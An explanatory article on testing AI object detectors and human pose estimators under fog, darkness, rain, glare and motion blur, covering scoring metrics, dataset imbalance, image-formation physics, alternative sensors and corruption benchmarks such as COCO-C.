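# Testing AI Detection of Objects and People, and Pose Estimation, Under Adverse Conditions

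## What detectors and pose estimators produce and how they are usually tested

Object detection finds the objects in an image and assigns each one to a class, such as "car" or "person". Human pose estimation locates parts of the body, such as the wrists and knees. Both rely on neural networks that learn from large collections of labelled photographs. Cars use detectors to brake for pedestrians, and search teams use them to look for missing people in drone footage. Pose estimators are used in healthcare, safety monitoring and driving. Most of the training photographs are clean images, meaning images taken in good light and weather. The systems also have to work at night and in fog, rain, smoke and glare, but the usual tests are a poor measure of whether they do.

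### Boxes, scores and average precision

A detector takes in an image and returns a list of entries, each with a box, a class and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) write the output as M(x) = ⟨c, p⟩, where M is the detector, x the image, c the class and p the box, given by its upper-left corner, width and height. The confidence score ranks the entries by how likely they are to be right, but entries with a score of 0.8 are not guaranteed to be right 80% of the time.

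Testers score such a list against true boxes, which human annotators draw beforehand. A program compares the reported boxes with the true ones by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector reports a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the two share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the reported box is 15 pixels off, the IoU is 0.45. A common rule counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so the first box would be correct and the second would be an error.

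The rule is stricter for small objects. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a large collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, instead matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, because a small error in the position of a pedestrian or bicycle can reduce the IoU of two 3D boxes to zero.

Matching proceeds from the highest confidence score downward, and each true object can match only one report. A report with no partner is a false positive, and a true object with no partner is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

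- Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct.
- Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold, the score above which the system accepts a candidate detection. Suppose a set of images contains four people and the detector produces five candidates, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40. The first, second and fourth are correct, the other two are wrong, and one person has no candidate. At a threshold of 0.8, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. At 0.5, both are 0.75. At 0.3, precision falls to 0.6 and recall stays at 0.75, because the only added candidate is wrong.

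Average precision (AP) does not require choosing a confidence threshold. The program sorts the detections from all images by confidence, works out the precision attainable at each of 101 recall values from 0 to 1, and takes the mean. Recall values that the detector never reaches count as zero. In the example, precision is 1 for recall up to 0.5, 0.75 for recall between 0.5 and 0.75, and 0 for higher recall, so AP is about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the object classes. The main score for COCO, a Microsoft collection of more than 300,000 everyday photographs that is now a standard test, also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists this as COCO's primary measure, alongside a lenient one at 0.5 alone (often written mAP50), a strict one at 0.75, and separate scores for small, medium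 and large objects.

AP depends only on the order of the scores, which matters a great deal in bad weather. If darkness halved every score in the example, the AP would still be 0.69, but a system with its threshold at 0.5 would now report nobody. Fielded systems use a threshold set in advance, and some testers do the same. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), for example, fixes the threshold using clean images.

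### Keypoints and human pose

A pose estimator returns keypoints, which are the image positions of body points. COCO's scheme has 17 of them for a person, among them the eyes, shoulders, wrists, hips and ankles. ("Pose" can also mean an object's position and orientation in space, which needs measures of its own.)

There are two ways to find the keypoints of several people at once. A top-down method runs a person detector and then looks for keypoints inside each box. A bottom-up method looks for all the wrists, knees and other keypoints in the whole image and then groups them into people. *PoseBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes top-down methods as more accurate and dominant in the field, and bottom-up methods as more efficient in crowds but heavily dependent on the grouping. The two can also fail differently, because if the person detector in a top-down system misses someone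 in the dark, the keypoint stage never processes that person.

IoU cannot score a point, since a point has no area. COCO uses object keypoint similarity (OKS) in its place:

OKS = Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ² / (2s²kᵢ²)) · δ(vᵢ > 0) / Σᵢ δ(vᵢ > 0)

The terms are as follows.

- dᵢ is the distance in pixels between the predicted position of keypoint i and the position that the annotator marked.
- s is the person's size in the image, the square root of the area that the person covers. Dividing by it makes an error of 10 pixels count for less on a large figure than on a small one.
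- kᵢ is a constant for the type of joint. *Hard hat wearing detection based on head keypoint localization* (2021) gives it as 2σᵢ, where σᵢ is the spread of the positions that different annotators chose for the same joint, relative to the person's size.
- vᵢ records whether the annotator labelled the keypoint. The factor δ(vᵢ > 0) is 1 if so and 0 if not, so that unlabelled keypoints drop out of both sums.

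The exponential turns each error into a similarity, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and falls towards 0 along a bell curve as the error grows. OKS is the mean of these similarities over the labelled keypoints.

The joint constants make a large difference to the score. *Calculate OKS(Object Keypoints Similarity) from two sets of keypoints*, a page of code on GitHub, lists COCO's values of σ as 0.025 for an eye, 0.062 for a wrist and 0.107 for a hip. If a person covers 10,000 pixels, so that s is 100, and the prediction is 10 pixels off at each of those points, the eye scores 0.14, the wrist 0.72 and the hip 0.90. People agree closely on where an eye is and much less on where a hip is under clothing, so the formula allows larger errors at the hip. If these three were the only labelled keypoints, the OKS would be 0.58. If the same person were twice as far away, with the same 10-pixel errors,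 it would be 0.31.

The rest of the scoring works as it does for boxes, with OKS in place of IoU. In *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation*, Ronchi and Perona (2017) described this procedure and examined differences between systems that the scores don't show. They compared the two leading entries in COCO's 2016 keypoint contest, a bottom-up system with an average precision of 0.608 and a top-down system with 0.598. Despite the similar scores, the bottom-up system put keypoints on the wrong person's body twice as often, while the top-down system had about 1% more keypoints that were not near any labelled body part.

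Leaving unlabelled keypoints out of the score can hide errors when image quality is poor. If a wrist is so deep in shadow that the annotator cannot place it, the wrist is not scored, and the pose estimator is not penalised for getting it wrong.

### The ordinary test and what it misses

Researchers usually gather one collection of images, train the model on most of it and test the model on the rest. COCO's keypoint set has over 118,000 training images and 5,000 for validation. In nuScenes, the training, validation and test parts have the same mix of countries, rain and night. This kind of test shows whether a model has merely memorised its training images, and it predicts performance on more images of the same kind. But by design it includes almost no distribution shift, which is a difference between the images a model learned from and those it processes in use, because the held-back images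 come from the same source as the training images.

One problem is that bad conditions are rare in most collections. Loh and Chan (2018), in *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, counted the low-light images in three collections that much of the field has relied on, and found roughly 565 in COCO (0.23%), 450 in ImageNet (0.03%) and 353 in PASCAL VOC (1.34%). Driving collections are more varied, but unevenly. Tu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *DriveDiTFit*, compared five of them. The figures are percentages, with night counted separately from weather.

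| Collection | Clear or cloudy | Rain | Snow | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100 | – | – | – | – |
| nuScenes | 78.1 | 21.9 | – | – | 11.6 |
| Waymo | 99.4 | 0.6 | – | – | 9.9 |
| Zenseact | 80.2 | 15.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 19.0 |
| BDD100K | 66.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 40.4 |

KITTI was the standard driving benchmark for years, but *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021) concludes that it cannot be used to assess robustness to bad weather. BDD100K appears much better suited to this, but its overall proportions of adverse conditions do not hold for every subset. *ACDC* (2021) reports that a manual check of the 10,000 BDD100K images with pixel-level labels found only 1,346 that showed fog, night, rain or snow.

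Fog is the worst case. BDD100K's validation set has 10,000 images, according to *Robust Onion* (2026), so a 0.1% share would be about ten foggy images. If those images contain ten people in total and a detector finds seven, the 95% confidence interval for its recall in fog is 0.35 to 0.93, so the detector could be poor or very good.

Overall recall can hide a model's failure in a rare condition. It is a weighted sum, Σ p_c R_c, where R_c is the recall in condition c and p_c is the share of people in the test who appear in that condition. For example, suppose a test includes 10,000 people, 300 of them in darkness. Model A finds 90% of the other 9,700 and none of the 300 in darkness, so it finds 8,730 people and has an overall recall of 0.873. Model B finds 86% in both conditions, so it finds 8,600 people and has an overall recall of 0.860. Model A therefore ranks higher on overall recall,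 even though it finds no one in darkness.

The ranking also depends on how many dark images the collectors happened to take. Without any change to either model, B overtakes A once more than about 4.4% of the people are in dark images. At 40%, roughly the share of night images in BDD100K, A would score 0.54 and B would still score 0.86.

The obvious remedy is to report a score for each condition, which is called disaggregated evaluation. This practice has been slow to spread in other fields too. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested commercial face recognition for decades with aggregate error rates, and did not break them down by race, sex, age and country of birth until 2019. In medical imaging, the problem is called hidden stratification, which *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*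 (2023) defines as good performance on a whole task with poor performance on a subset. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), for example, a model for detecting enlarged hearts had a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) ranging from 0.10 to 0.98 across subgroups.

An automatic search found those subgroups, and they showed wider gaps than groups formed from the usual patient and scanner records. Labels used in weather testing can also be too broad to reveal failures. The tag "night", for example, covers both a bright shopping street and an unlit lane. Loh and Chan distinguish ten kinds of low light, from scenes with hardly any visible detail to twilight and objects in daytime shadow. A single score for "night" averages over such differences, so it can hide a failure in the unlit lane.

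Scores broken down by condition are still hard to interpret, because the scene, camera or target changes along with the condition. Caesar and colleagues scored three detectors on the night scenes in the nuScenes validation set. Compared with the whole set, mAP was 55% and 58% lower for two detectors that used cameras, and 36% lower for one that used only lidar, a sensor that measures distance with its own laser pulses and does not need daylight. Darkness can hardly explain the lidar detector's drop, and whatever caused it probably enlarged the drops for the camera detectors too.

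Caesar and colleagues mention two likely causes. Night scenes contain very few objects, and annotators find it harder to label objects they can barely see. Location is a third possible cause. Of the 850 scenes that *DualCross* (2023) uses, 99 are at night and 383 come from Singapore. The way *PreSight* (2024) divides the scenes implies that at least 66 of the 99 night scenes come from two Singapore districts. Comparing night scenes with the whole set therefore partly means comparing Singapore with Boston, where the vehicles and vegetation differ and traffic drives on the other side of the road. Location probably explains little here, since the same detectors lost only 1% to 8% across all the Singapore scenes. Researchers can check this because nuScenes records the city of each scene.

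Weather labels can also be misleading. In nuScenes, "rain" includes any scene with drops on the windscreen, whether or not rain is still falling. One of the camera detectors scored 3% higher on scenes labelled "rain" than overall.

Comparisons between collections are worse in this respect. Loh and Chan's dark images come from photo-sharing sites, films and phones, and average 3.2 labelled objects each. The bright COCO images they are compared with average 4.5. If a detector does worse on the dark set, the cause could be the light, the cameras or the number of objects, because all three differ.

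### Changing one condition at a time

A controlled test varies one condition and keeps the scene, the target and the system the same. For example, testers could photograph the same 300 people from the same spot with the lamps on and then off, and run models A and B on both sets of pictures. If A's recall falls from 0.90 to zero, darkness is the cause, because nothing else changed. The testers also choose how many pictures to take in the dark, so they can take enough for a narrow confidence interval instead of relying on a small subset of a larger dataset.

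Software can do something similar with existing pictures. Pettersen and Zhu add synthetic fog, rain, snow or darkness to an ordinary road image in increasing strength, until the detector no longer gives the same result as on the original. A result counts as the same if the class matches and the new box overlaps the original box by more than a set amount. They argue that mAP and IoU fail to capture robustness, and their procedure measures the severity at which a detection first fails, which neither metric provides. However, because the reference is the detector's output on the clean image, a box that is wrong in clear weather and just as wrong in fog counts as a success.

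A controlled test measures R_c, the recall in each condition, but not p_c, the weight in the sum for how often that condition occurs. An operator who knows what share of a vehicle's journeys take place at night or in fog can use those figures for p_c, instead of the proportions in a set of test images.

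## What darkness, fog, rain, glare and motion do to an image

A tester who varies one condition at a time has to state its strength in terms that another tester can reproduce, such as "50 m of visibility" rather than "thick fog". The physics of image formation provides such units. It also predicts which cues the image loses first, whether contrast, colour, edges, a person's outline or the detail of the limbs.

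In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object's size in pixels is 1,000 times its real size divided by its distance. A person 1.7 m tall is therefore 170 pixels high at 10 m and 57 pixels high at 30 m.

### Fog, smoke and dust

Fog droplets scatter light. They deflect some of the light that travels from a person to the camera, so less of it arrives. They also deflect light from the sky into the camera, and this added light, called airlight, covers the picture with a grey veil. The Koschmieder model, named after Harald Koschmieder, who published the underlying law in 1924, combines the two effects:

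I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

- I is the brightness that the camera records at a pixel, and J is the brightness it would record in clear air.
- A is the brightness of the fog itself, where it is so deep that nothing shows through.
- t is the transmission, the share of the object's light that arrives.
- d is the distance in metres, and β is the attenuation coefficient, which gives the density of the fog per metre.

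A coat and the wall right behind it are at nearly the same distance from the camera, so subtracting one equation from the other cancels the airlight and leaves I₁ − I₂ = (J₁ − J₂)t. Fog therefore shrinks the difference in brightness between them to t times its value in clear air.

Visibility expresses β as a distance. A black object has J = 0, so its contrast against a horizon of brightness A equals t. Visibility V is the distance at which this contrast falls to a threshold ε, so V = ln(1/ε)/β, which is about 3/β for a threshold of 5% and 3.9/β for 2%.

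Both thresholds are in use. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, traces the 2% to Koschmieder in *Measurement of Visibility*. Aviation uses 5%, because runway markings contrast less with the ground around them than a dark object does with the sky. Other proposals range from 0.77% to 20%. In fog with β at 0.06 per metre, those extremes would give visibilities of 81 m and 27 m. All these thresholds are for human observers, and a neural network may need more contrast or less.

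Mixing the conventions for visibility causes errors. According to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*, the automatic sensors at British weather stations measure the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5%. Software that adds fog to pictures often uses 2%, which makes V equal to 3.912/β. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, uses this formula, and so does *A ROS2 Based Human-in-the-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (Pandey, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026). If a weather sensor measures visibility in fog as 50 m, the formula gives 65 m for the same fog.

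For a person 30 m away in 50 m visibility, the 5% definition gives a β of 0.06 per metre and a t of exp(−1.8), or about 0.17. (The 2% definition gives a t of about 0.10.) If the coat has a brightness of 40 in clear air and the wall 120, on a linear scale up to 255, and the fog has a brightness of 200, then in the fog the coat appears at about 174 and the wall at about 187. The difference between them falls from 80 to 13. If there is only deep fog behind the person, the difference is 26, so the person is easier to pick out against an open road than against a nearby building.

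With good estimates of A and t, software can restore the picture's contrast by solving the equation for J, which gives J = (I − A(1 − t))/t. But dividing by 0.17 also makes the noise, the random errors in the pixel values, about six times larger.

A value of β only describes a fog if the distance has a unit. Foggy Cityscapes, a well-known set of street pictures with added fog, measures depth in metres and uses values from 0.005 to 0.02, where 0.02 corresponds to a visibility of about 150 m. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues, 2026) uses values from 0.4 to 3.6, but it measures depth on a relative scale from 0 to 1 and warns that its β is not comparable with that of other studies.

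The model also treats large and small features alike. Lee and Shang (2016), in *Visibility*, argue that this is wrong in dense fog and dust storms. Droplets scatter much of the light roughly forwards, so it arrives slightly displaced. This light is lost for fine details, which it blurs, but much of the scattered light from a broad object still appears to come from somewhere on that object. Lee and Shang therefore replace β for broad targets with a smaller coefficient that counts only absorption and backward scattering. In their photographs of Beijing in a dust storm, buildings are visible but their windows are not.

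The argument is theoretical and concerns the human eye, but the same geometry applies to a camera. It suggests that a person's outline stays visible at greater distances than the detail of their arms and hands, so a detector might find someone whose pose can no longer be made out.

The assumption that light falls evenly along the whole path also fails at night. The car's own headlights supply the airlight, which is strongest close to the car, where the beam is brightest. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes the visible beam as the Tyndall effect. Lamps that shine towards the camera follow a different law, weakening as exp(−βd)/d², so how far away they are visible depends on their power as well as on the fog. Oncoming headlights can be visible from farther away than an unlit pedestrian.

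Fog also removes colour. Its droplets are large compared with the wavelength of visible light and scatter all colours about equally, so every colour shifts towards grey. Smoke particles are often much smaller and scatter blue light more than red, so β differs between the colour channels. Dust tints the airlight. Vinaykumar and Kamasani use a neutral grey A for smoke and a brown one for dust.

### Darkness

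Photographers measure lost light in stops, and each stop halves the light that reaches the sensor. The strongest low-light setting that Vinaykumar and Kamasani use is a loss of 4.47 stops, which leaves 2^−4.47, or about 4.5%, of the light. They describe it as a dim dusk exposure rather than darkness.

Darkness does lasting damage to an image because each pixel collects fewer photons, the particles of light. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that receives N photons on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. This variation is called photon noise, and it gives a signal-to-noise ratio of N/√N, or √N. A pixel that collects 1,000 photons has a ratio of about 32. After a loss of 4.47 stops, a factor of about 22, it collects 45 photons and the ratio falls to about 7. Software can restore the brightness by multiplying every pixel value by 22, but this multiplies the noise as well,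 so the ratio stays at about 7.

Read noise comes from the electronics that turn a pixel's charge into a number, and it doesn't decrease as the light dims. Suppose it is equivalent to 5 photons, so that the total noise at N photons is √(N + 25). At 1,000 photons, read noise hardly matters. At 45 photons, it lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 6.7 to 5.4. If the light falls by a further 4.47 stops, the pixel collects only 2 photons, and read noise lowers the ratio from 1.4 to 0.4.

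A detector needs differences between pixels. If a coat is 20% darker than its background, the difference in good light is 200 photons against noise of about 32, which is clear even in a single pixel. At 45 photons per pixel, the difference is 9 against noise of about 7. Averaging over n pixels improves this ratio by √n, so it reaches 27 for a torso of 400 pixels but only 4 for a wrist of 9 pixels. Darkness therefore removes texture, weak edges and limb detail well before it removes a large outline. Camera noise reduction averages pixels in a similar way and can smooth away a hand along with the noise. Colour also becomes unreliable early, because a hue is a difference between several noisy readings.

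It is less clear which of these changes makes a detector fail. Vinaykumar and Kamasani do not establish whether the detectors in their tests failed because of low brightness, noise or the blue tint they added to imitate twilight. The cause matters because software can correct brightness and tint but cannot recover light that the camera never captured.

### Motion blur

A longer exposure collects more photons, but anything that moves during it smears. For an object that crosses the view at speed v and distance d, the length of the smear in pixels is fvT/d, where f is the focal length in pixels and T the exposure time. A runner at 5 m/s, 10 m from the camera, moves 17 cm in an exposure of 1/30 s, which is about 17 pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The runner's trunk is about 50 pixels wide and a forearm about 8, so the trunk roughly keeps its shape while the forearm spreads over a strip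 more than twice its width. Edges that lie across the direction of motion blur most, and edges parallel to it stay fairly sharp.

At a daylight exposure of 1/1,000 s, the same runner's smear is half a pixel. Making up for a loss of 4.47 stops through exposure time alone would require about 1/45 s and lengthen the smear to 11 pixels. Anyone setting up a camera for night use has to choose between noise and blur, unless they can add light or fit a lens that lets in more.

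When a person moves, the smear and the person's image both shrink with distance, so in the example the smear is always about a tenth of the runner's height. But camera shake smears near and far objects by the same number of pixels. If the camera turns at 10° per second during a 1/30 s exposure, the smear is about 6 pixels, which is small compared with a person at 10 m but more than half the width of a person at 50 m.

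A blur's length in pixels is therefore hard to interpret without the target's size. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled their synthetic blur to the size of the picture. At the strongest setting, it was 100 pixels long in one collection of drone images and 16 in another, although most people in both filled boxes with areas between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels. Their three detectors found at most 0.3% of the people in the first collection and 33% to 48% in the second. The most likely reason for this difference is blur length relative to body size, but they did not run the matched test that would confirm it.

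### Rain, wet lenses, glare and compression

A raindrop falls at several metres per second, so it appears as a streak. With an exposure of 1/100 s, a 2 mm drop falling at 6 m/s, 2 m from the camera, leaves a streak about 30 pixels long and 1 pixel wide. These streaks add false edges, nearly all in the same direction. Drops farther away are too small to show individually, but together they lower contrast much as fog does.

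These two effects make the severity of rain hard to judge from an image. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found no usable image statistic for the severity of their synthetic rain, because the streaks raise the measured strength of edges while the veil's blur lowers it. Visibility is also a weaker guide in rain than in fog, and WMO advises using it with more care in rain, snow and blowing sand. Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, instead give the rain rate in an indoor hall, from 20 to 100 millimetres per hour. They also note that wet ground reflects the scene and suggest that the reflections could lower a detector's confidence, for example for cars.

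Drops on the lens or windscreen replace part of the view with a blurred and distorted patch, because a drop that close to the camera is far out of focus and bends light like a small lens. The patch can hide a person even when the air is clear. It usually stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves, and software can use this to recognise it. The rain rate is a poor guide to whether drops are blocking the view, because a drop can remain after the rain has stopped.

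Glare comes from a source much brighter than the rest of the scene, such as a low sun, a headlight or a reflection on water. Some of its light scatters inside the lens and spreads across the picture. If this stray light is four times as bright as the background, it cuts every contrast to a fifth, even in clear weather. The source can also saturate the pixels it falls on. A pixel holds a limited charge, and once it is full it records the same maximum value however much more light arrives. Later processing cannot recover the detail lost there. A shorter exposure avoids saturation but darkens everything else. Cutting the exposure by three stops, for example, leaves an eighth of the light from a pedestrian in the shadows beside the headlights.

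Glare also adds bright shapes that a detector can mistake for objects. When Vinaykumar and Kamasani added strong sun glint to drone pictures, the false positives of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, rose from 33 to 655, and its precision fell from 0.967 to 0.513. Its recall also fell, from 0.879 to 0.629, but recall doesn't count false positives, so measuring recall alone would have missed much of the harm.

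Compression happens after the camera has formed the picture, and it can make the earlier damage worse. Common formats such as JPEG divide a picture into small blocks, describe each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and round the strength of each pattern. If the encoder rounds a fine pattern to multiples of 20, a fabric texture with a strength of 40 in clear air keeps its strength of 40. In fog with a transmission of 0.17, its strength is about 7, which rounds to zero. Noise from a dark scene also takes many bits to encode, which leaves fewer for real detail when the data rate is fixed.

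### Distance and size in pixels

Fog that is harmless at 10 m can hide everything at 50 m. The figures below are for the same camera and 50 m visibility by the 5% definition.

| Distance | Height of a 1.7 m person | Width of an 8 cm forearm | Transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 170 pixels | 8 pixels | 0.55 |
| 20 m | 85 pixels | 4 pixels | 0.30 |
| 30 m | 57 pixels | 2.7 pixels | 0.17 |
| 50 m | 34 pixels | 1.6 pixels | 0.05 |
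| 100 m | 17 pixels | 0.8 pixels | 0.0025 |

As distance increases, a person's size in the image and the transmission of the air both fall, and their effects multiply. If the noise per pixel stays the same, the ratio of the person's contrast to the noise, averaged over the body, is proportional to exp(−βd)/d. Moving the person from 10 m to 30 m cuts this ratio to a third in clear air and to a tenth in this fog. When headlights are the only source of light, the light that falls on the person also drops with the square of the distance, so each doubling of distance loses two stops even without fog.

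Human eyes have a similar limit. The contrast an observer needs depends on the target's angular size and the brightness around it, according to the *Threshold contrast* entry in the American Meteorological Society's glossary. WMO tells its observers to judge visibility by objects at least half a degree across, because smaller ones disappear at shorter distances. A person half a metre wide spans less than half a degree beyond about 57 m, so a reported visibility of 100 m does not mean an observer could see a pedestrian at 100 m.

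A longer lens puts more pixels on the person, but it leaves t unchanged and lengthens any motion blur. A report of a detector's performance "in 50 m visibility" therefore also needs the target's distance and its size in pixels.

### Thermal cameras, lidar and radar

Thermal cameras record infrared light that warm surfaces emit, typically at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. They need no lamp or daylight, which is why Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend them for night searches. These wavelengths also pass through fine smoke much better than visible light does, since most smoke particles are far smaller than the wavelength. Fog droplets are often about as large as the wavelength or larger, so thick fog can still block the view. A thermal image shows differences in temperature, so a person can blend into ground or walls that are as warm as their skin and clothing. Most thermal cameras also have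 fewer pixels than ordinary ones, so they show less detail in a distant person's limbs.

Lidar does not need daylight either, but its pulses have to cross the fog twice, so fog multiplies the return from an object by t², but daylight contrast in a camera only by t. Lidar usually uses near-infrared light, for which fog is about as dense as for visible light. For the person at 30 m in 50 m visibility, t² is about 0.03. The droplets also reflect part of each pulse. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) simulates this by computing one return from the solid object and one from the fog and keeping the stronger. Where the fog's return is stronger, the lidar registers a point in mid-air, so it can report false obstacles as well as miss real ones.

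Distance measurements can still help to read a person's posture when colour and contrast are gone. Pandey and colleagues tested a system that reads arm signals given to a drone. At a visibility of 10 m, it classified 77% of the gestures correctly from depth (the distance at each pixel) and 24% from colour pictures. However, the fog was simulated, and a model had estimated the depth values for the real people in the test. The result shows that depth contains enough information to recognise most of the gestures, but it doesn't show whether a real depth sensor could capture that information through such fog.

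Radar is the sensor least affected by fog. Car radars commonly use radio waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, and these waves pass through fog with little loss. Raindrops are closer to the wavelength in size, so heavy rain weakens the signal and adds unwanted echoes. Radar's main drawback is its low resolution. The smallest angle an antenna can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width, or about 2.3° for an antenna 10 cm wide. At 30 m this angle spans 1.2 m, more than twice the width of a person, so the radar can detect that something is standing in the fog but cannot locate a wrist. One pixel of the camera covers 3 cm at the same distance.

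## Test sets made by corrupting clean images

Software can apply the equations for fog, noise and blur to a clean image and produce a degraded copy. According to *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (2023), most research on the robustness of detectors uses corrupted copies of clean collections. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a set of labelled clean images, such as COCO's 5,000 validation images.
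2. Apply one corruption, such as fog, to every image at several severities, usually five, and save a copy of the whole set at each severity.
3. Keep the original labels. Fog doesn't move anyone, so the true boxes are still in the right place.
4. Run the detector on each copy and score it. The scores fill a table with a row for each corruption and a column for each severity.

The test is controlled because every cell of the table covers the same people in front of the same backgrounds. The labels are also more reliable than those for real night pictures, because the annotators could see everyone when they drew the boxes. Rare conditions such as fog are no harder to produce than common ones. The procedure is also quick. Pettersen and Zhu tested four detectors on 57,400 corrupted images within 11 hours on a desktop computer.

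However, software changes only the picture. On a real foggy night, drivers also turn on their lights, the road is wet and the camera lengthens its exposure. Only comparisons with tests in real conditions can show how well synthetic results predict real ones.

### From ImageNet-C to COCO-C

The usual design comes from image classification, in which a network names the main object in a picture without drawing a box. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities to the ImageNet validation images. The corruptions fall into four groups:

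- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a network performs on corruptions it was not trained on. To keep the hardest corruptions from dominating the result, they divide a network's errors on each corruption, summed over the five severities, by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet-50, a later network, misclassified 23.9% of clean images against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its corruption errors averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's. But when they measured how much error rates rose from clean to corrupted images, they found almost no progress between the two generations, which suggests that the newer networks did better on corrupted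 images mainly because they were more accurate overall.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to three detection collections and named the results Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. They condense the 75 cells into two numbers, mean performance under corruption (mPC) and relative performance under corruption (rPC):

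mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P_c,s

rPC = mPC / P_clean

P_c,s is the detector's score under corruption c at severity s, N_c is the number of corruptions (15), N_s is the number of severities (5), and P_clean is the score on clean images.

The two numbers can disagree, as a small example shows. Chhipa et al. (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, tested detectors that search for whatever a user describes in words. The table shows their COCO-C results for two of these detectors, under two corruptions at the two mildest severities. Scores are AP averaged over IoU thresholds, in percent.

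| Detector | Clean | Pixelation 1 | Pixelation 2 | Contrast 1 | Contrast 2 | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT | 26.4 | 24.8 | 24.3 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 22.4 | 85% |
| YOLO-World | 39.3 | 23.4 | 13.5 | 29.7 | 21.8 | 22.1 | 56% |

The two detectors do about equally well on these corrupted images, although YOLO-World has lost far more of its clean score. For someone choosing a detector for bad conditions, mPC matters more than rPC, since a high rPC can reflect a poor clean score. But the detectors' similar mPC depends on weighting pixelation and contrast equally. YOLO-World is better at low contrast and worse at pixelation, so one detector would be clearly better for a tester who expected mostly one of these conditions. The full mPC has the same weakness, because it weights all 15 corruptions equally, however often each occurs in use.

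Michaelis and colleagues obtained these scores for Faster R-CNN:

| Test set | Clean | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-C | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO-C | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes-C | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

Part of Pascal-C's advantage may come from its measure, which is AP at an IoU of 0.5. COCO-C and Cityscapes-C both use AP averaged over that threshold and stricter ones. The detector has almost the same clean score on these two sets, but its score drops much more on Cityscapes-C, whose street scenes contain many small objects.

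Michaelis and colleagues also found that improving a detector's backbone helped more on corrupted images than improving its head. A larger backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the picture, raised the clean score on COCO by 5.0 points and mPC by 5.2. A more elaborate head, the part that turns features into boxes, raised the clean score by 4.1 points but mPC by only 1.9. They suggest that a better head cannot extract much more once the corruption has damaged the features. The best model they tested, Hybrid Task Cascade with a strong backbone and extra training data, reached an mPC of 32.7 and an rPC of 65%.

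Later detectors score higher on clean images but still degrade on corrupted ones. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR all lose mAP steadily on COCO as severity rises. At the strongest pixelation in the tests by Chhipa et al., OWL-ViT scored 8.5 and YOLO-World 0.6. Grounding DINO fell from 48.4 on clean images to 23.3 at the mildest pixelation, but only to 21.5 at the next level. Because the score halved and then barely changed, the clean figure likely came from a different set-up, in which case an rPC for this model would be misleading.

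Other researchers have used this design with new kinds of data. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* adds two test sets of aerial pictures, and *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions* applies 27 corruptions to camera and lidar data from KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo.

### Faults inside the camera

Camera faults can degrade images, as weather does. The project site *real worldbenchmark* presents sixteen corruptions that imitate damaged sensors and bugs in the camera's image pipeline, the steps that turn sensor readings into a finished picture. A companion page, *systematic evaluation results*, groups them by whether the damage is to the camera, the image signal processor (the chip that computes colours and brightness) or the circuit board. The project applies them at five severities to COCO and BDD100K.

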